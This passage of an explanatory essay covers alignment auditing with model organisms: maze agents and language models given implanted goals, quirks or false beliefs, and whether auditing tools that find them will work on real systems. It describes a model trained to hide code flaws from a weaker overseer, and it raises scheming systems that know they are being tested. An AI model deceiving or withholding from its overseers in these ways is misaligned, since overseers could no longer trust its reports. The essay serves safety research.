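One baseline makes the gain from gradients look less impressive. A simple program with no access to the network searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers, then predicted each new case by a vote among those trees. It scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with false explanations, where relevance patching scored almost the same. The program had an unfair advantage because it searched only for decision trees and the rule was a decision tree. But its results show that GPT-5.1 hadn't used all the information in the ten answers.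 The theorem limits what a tool can add for a perfect reader, but an imperfect reader can also gain from a tool that only draws attention to evidence the reader already has. Some of the 3 to 5 points may come from this kind of help.

*Pando* also let an AI agent try to improve on these methods. In about 25 hours and 78 experiments, the agent gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching. These results all come from a small model, short rules and facts with clear labels. The auditor also couldn't choose its ten questions, although choosing good ones is a large part of a real investigation.

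### What a game or simulator could borrow

The randomly drawn rule is the most useful thing to copy. A builder could draw a small decision tree over ten yes-or-no features of a level, such as whether the door is red, whether there is a key and whether the cheese is nearer than the gem, and train a mouse to follow it instead of training it to want cheese or a gem. For example, a mouse might go for the cheese if the door is red and there is a key, and for the gem otherwise. A program can produce hundreds of these rules and mark the answers without a judge. The chance of guessing correctly is also known. Ten features make 45 possible pairs, so for a rule with two features, a random guess names the right pair about 2% of the time.

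Unlike the models in *Pando*, which only classify cases, these mice would have to act on their rules. They would need the same certification as any other mice, since a mouse could learn "red door" as a shortcut for the whole rule. The builder would also have to limit how many levels the auditor gets. An auditor who could change one feature at a time and watch the mouse might soon work out the rule, and a white-box tool would then add nothing. In *Pando*, relevance patching's advantage was about 10 points when the auditor saw only three answers, and it shrank as the auditor saw more.

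A mouse can't explain its behaviour, but a builder can still control how much that behaviour reveals about its goal. One set of recordings could show the mouse at forks where its rule affects which way it turns. A second could show only levels where the cheese and the gem are down the same corridor. In a third, the cheese could always be in the corner, which would suggest the wrong goal. If a language model played a text version of the maze, the builder could directly train it to give true explanations, false ones or none, as *Pando* does.

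Builders of text worlds could also use the news-article test from Marks and colleagues. If an agent is supposed to collect whatever the game's scorer rewards, the builder could mention in passing that the scorer now rewards blue cups. An agent with that objective should start collecting them, while one that has only learned to pick up the previously rewarded objects should ignore them.

Finally, a simulator could separate the effects of two kinds of access that varied together in the Anthropic game, where the team without the training data also lacked the weights and had different members. Four groups of auditors would examine the same certified mice. One group would get the network's weights, one the training levels, one both, and one neither. With a few hundred mice and an AI auditor that starts afresh for each audit, a builder could measure how much each kind of access helps.

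## Judging whether results carry over to real systems

Suppose a tool has correctly named the goals of 90 out of 100 certified mice. Its builder would like to conclude that it will also work on other mice from the same batch, mice trained by another method, networks whose goals nobody planned, and eventually much more capable AI systems, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

Biologists have a similar problem when they study fruit flies to learn about people, and AI researchers have borrowed their term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes philosophers' work on what biological model organisms represent and what justifies choosing them. Laboratory mice are informative about people partly because the two species share ancestors. A maze-running network and a chatbot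 have no such connection, so researchers need experiments to justify generalising from one to the other.

### Other agents made the same way

A confidence interval calculated from 100 mice applies only to other mice trained the same way. Even among those mice, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new random seed can produce a different goal. They warn that an explanation of one network's behaviour may not hold after retraining.

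Auditing results seem steadier across language models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Szablewski and colleagues trained models to believe false facts about baking cakes, then repeated the training with the same data in two other orders. Auditing tools got nearly the same scores each time. But the tools did badly on most of these models to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

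The two results are compatible. The cake models shared their initial weights, and their training data specified the false facts. The mice started from different random weights, and their reward didn't specify whether the line's colour or its shape mattered. A tool's success rate might therefore carry over to a new batch of mice even if the individual goals don't, but each new mouse still needs its own certification.

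### Agents made another way

Changing the training method makes a much larger difference. Szablewski's team gave small language models three harmless quirks: the false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They installed each quirk with all seven of their methods. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the training until nearly every version showed its quirk at a rate within about six percentage points of the reference version's rate.

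One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned by imitating them. The success rate was 10.8% in a more realistic version, where the researchers inserted the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original training. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to audit; the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. Even using a new source of training data for the submarine habit changed the scores.

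If methods differ this much, testing more agents from a single method adds little. Let σ be the standard deviation of a tool's success rate across training methods, and let v be the average variance of individual results within a method. With k methods and m agents from each, the standard error of the overall success rate is

√(σ²/k + v/(km)).

Suppose σ and v are both 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.20 with 200 mice from one method and about 0.07 with 20 mice from each of ten methods. The second figure assumes that the ten methods are a random sample of the ones that matter, which is optimistic.

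Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one reason why some model organisms are so easy to audit. They ran 33 narrowly trained models and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five positions j in a text, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ_new − hⱼ_old),

where h is the vector of activations. The texts had nothing to do with the narrow training, but the differences revealed its subject. For a model trained on the false cake facts, translating δ into words produced "culinary". When the researchers added δ to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking.

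An AI investigator with this evidence and five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the evidence, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a network can reduce its errors with a constant bias towards that subject. In three models, they replaced the activations along the direction of this bias with the original model's. All three then predicted the training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A tool that detects a constant bias may therefore do very well on model organisms and find nothing in an ordinary chatbot. Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Narrow finetuning is different*. False facts that Slocum had implanted came up even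 in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the models too easy to audit to be useful as a test.

The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data, but its effect varies, so a builder should measure it instead of assuming that it makes a test more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much unrelated text as possible. When it made up half the data, their investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Szablewski's team tried the same proportion and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the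 original model's.

### Damage from training

Wang, Bau and Wallace also show that a model organism can behave as intended but be damaged in other ways. They re-examined 80 models from *Pando*, which had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". These models kept about 86% of the original model's score on a conversation test, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original's.

The researchers then trained new models on the same decision rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*, but the correlation doesn't establish this or show that the tool would have beaten its baseline on undamaged models.

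Damage doesn't always make a model harder to audit. Wang and colleagues trained 163 models with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with a racial bias, a white-box tool found more information about the bias in those that kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it found less in those that remained better at conversation (−0.40). A builder therefore can't correct a tool's score simply by adding or subtracting an allowance for damage.

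Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports a more obvious problem in some of the *AuditBench* models. Of 18,584 completions from versions built on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, one model answered that it was the fictional system's style of communication. An auditor could learn a lot from such leaks without using a method that would work on a real system.

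Commenters disputed how much else was wrong. One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that the main results came from the Llama versions, and that the Qwen versions' broken reasoning probably came from training them without reasoning. Another commenter noted that we should expect a model trained to write poetically or flatter people to follow precise instructions less well. These are reasonable objections to some of Arcadia's benchmark scores, but they don't explain the leaks.

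Brown and Young found that reversing the order of training could also substantially change what a game-playing agent preferred when its two training goals shared a colour or shape. Although this finding is about the agents' goals rather than how well tools find them, it means that a test containing only agents trained on a red cross and then a red ring could miss preferences that the opposite order would produce.

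### Goals that nobody planned

When nobody implanted a behaviour, an experiment can provide the answer key in place of the builder's intentions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from language models, mostly on prompts from real conversations. An AI investigator then edited each prompt and sampled new answers to find the cause, much as a builder moves the cheese to see where the mouse goes. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Each investigation cost a dollar or two.

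The researchers used these experiments to test three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. An AI predictor read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could call one of the tools up to five times. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by 15 points or less.

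None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both of the main target models and for predictors from three companies. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings did not change the result. All three tools had been useful in earlier auditing games.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted secrets are easier to find because they show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a cake in a discussion of tax. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt already, so the predictor needs the connection between that cause and the behaviour. That connection appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

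Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In these cases, the tools may have added little even as a way to suggest hypotheses rather than settle them.

This is good evidence that success on implanted behaviour may not carry over to real systems. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a goal should affect behaviour in many contexts, while misreading "max" and "min" is a mistake in one. The study also excluded tools that edit activations, since an edit could reproduce the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess, though interventions provided some of the best evidence in the maze and Sokoban experiments.

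Agents trained in games can learn unplanned goals that are more persistent, as Langosco's corner-seeking mouse did. The builder of an auditing tool could tune it on mice that learned the goals they were rewarded for, then test it on mice like Langosco's.

For language models, there are at least two other sources. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests honesty and lie-detection methods on censored Chinese models, which withhold real knowledge that the researchers did not implant. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) suggests using faults discovered after a model's release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. However, the list of known faults would be incomplete, and a newer AI auditor's training data may describe them.

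### Much more capable systems

Researchers can't test a tool on systems that don't exist yet, but they can make today's test harder than the real problem is likely to be. In *Three types of model organism* (2026), Francis Rhys Ward calls models built for such tests worst-case model organisms. If a method works on a model that researchers have optimised to defeat it, there is more reason to expect it to work on a model that nobody has optimised against it.

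Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model of this kind. It inspects computer code and reports the flaws that a weaker overseer would probably find anyway, but hides those the overseer would miss. They argue that such a model needs three properties:

- Selectivity: it withholds information only where the overseer would also fail.
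- Robustness: it keeps withholding the information when people try to extract it.
- Retention: it still has the information. Otherwise a method could fail because there is nothing left to extract.

When an AI questioner had ten turns to extract the hidden flaws, six comparison models revealed between 31% and 57% of them, and the new model revealed none. The new model still named the flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did. Success on one of the easier models would therefore have given little evidence of how well the questioner's method works.

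But the researchers designed the model's defences knowing most of the methods they would test. The model also stopped concealing the answer after much longer training on unrelated text. Anyone who could read the model's private reasoning would see the answer there, but a more capable system might work it out without writing it down.

A worst case built with today's models may also be easier than the real one. A commenter on Ward's post argues that model organisms can show that a failure is possible but can never prove that it won't happen. Ward replies that researchers need good reasons, not just hope, to believe their test is harder than the real case.

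Preparing for more capable systems is in tension with studying natural behaviour. The forum comment *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* argues that artificial problems will often be better stand-ins for future problems than the natural faults of current models are, because future systems may know when they are being tested and may be scheming. For example, prefilled answers may extract secrets today only because current models don't check for prefilling.

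### When an easy test is informative

The case for simple tests starts from failures. If a tool can't distinguish a cheese-seeker from a gem-seeker in a small network, with the weights and every fact about the maze available, it seems unlikely to find a hidden goal in a frontier model. Suppose that any tool that works on real systems would also pass the easy test. Then

P(works | pass) = P(works) / P(pass) and P(works | fail) = 0.

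If a tool has a 10% chance of working on real systems and a 50% chance of passing the easy test, passing raises its chance of working on them to 20% and failing lowers it to zero.

However, a tool may fail the easy test for an irrelevant reason. The logit lens needs a vocabulary, which a maze network lacks. An oracle trained on a language model's activations has not been trained on those of a maze network. If a tool that works on real systems has only a 70% chance of passing in the maze, failing lowers the probability that it works on real systems from 10% to 6%, and passing raises it to 14%. Having a language model play a text version of the maze would remove some of this mismatch. A tool might also fail because the mouse acts on reflexes and has no represented goal to find.

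The other argument is that a testbed can measure what nobody can safely or directly measure in the real system. Engineers put rocket parts in wind tunnels and vacuum chambers before a launch, for example. Karvonen and colleagues make a related argument for their own test. Predicting the result of an edited prompt isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could run the prompt. But if a tool fails when its answers can be checked, it deserves less trust on the questions where people need it most, which can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

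Whether results carry over to real systems depends on whether the testbed reproduces what makes the real problem hard. Wind tunnels work because engineers can use a theory of airflow to scale their measurements. Goal auditing has no comparable theory, so someone building a testbed can easily leave out what makes the problem hard. For example, methods have scored well on TrojAI, a benchmark for finding planted triggers, by searching for simple patterns, because most of its triggers happened to be simple.

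### Should auditing scores guide research?

In the 2025 post, Marks proposed that researchers judge auditing tools by how much they raise the success rate of AI auditors on standard tests. People who design neural networks can check whether a new design predicts text better, but alignment researchers often have no agreed way to tell whether a project is working. Marks added many caveats, including that only one high-quality test for open-ended audits existed at the time. Marks also wrote that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from model organisms.

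Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, arguing that great science produces new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones, and that nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory would solve. Ngo thought bad metrics were worse than none, because they lead people to optimise a stand-in that somebody else designed when they should be trying to understand misalignment. Marks agreed about bad metrics, but replied that Ngo hadn't explained what was wrong with this one. Marks also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

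Fabien Roger thought building good model organisms was the hard part and provided most of the value. Roger expected most methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given model, so a tool that obviously helps matters much more than one that raises an auditor's success rate from 50% to 60%. Marks agreed that building model organisms is hard, estimating that the one in the Anthropic game took 8 to 12 person-months, but defended AI auditors because they make a test repeatable.

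Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test cases would be unlike the misalignment people most fear. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well, but he didn't expect it to work on the most worrying systems. Very capable systems might be bad at keeping secrets too, but then they would be much easier to audit.

The later studies mostly support Roger and Greenblatt, but they also illustrate Ngo's objection. A researcher trying to raise average scores on narrowly trained models could have spent years getting better at detecting traces that ordinary training doesn't leave. However, researchers discovered this problem by scoring the tools on natural behaviour, where they failed. Scores seem useful as long as researchers keep changing the test, but trying to maximise scores on a fixed test seems risky.

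### Checks for a claimed result

- Look for separate scores for each training method. An average over 50 agents made the same way says little about agents made differently.
- Check whether the agents being compared show their behaviour equally often. If they don't, a tool may only be doing better on the more blatant ones.
- Find out whether the tool needs the original model for comparison. Szablewski's team found that their tools generally did better with one, but an outside auditor may have nothing suitable to compare a real system with.
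- See whether the tool still works on models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model, or on agents whose training covered many subjects.
- Ask the model about something unrelated, or give the mouse an ordinary maze. If it repeats its training documents or can't find its way, the result may depend on the damage.
- If a tool failed, look for a case of the same kind where it is known to work. Without one, the failure may only show that the tool doesn't suit that type of network.
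- If a tool extracted a secret, check whether simple questioning would have done so. If it didn't, check that the model still had the secret.
- Look for at least one behaviour that nobody implanted, with an answer established by experiment.
- Compare the claim with the agents in the test. A result from 100 mice trained to seek cheese or a gem supports a claim about similar mice, and a claim about chatbots needs tests on chatbots.
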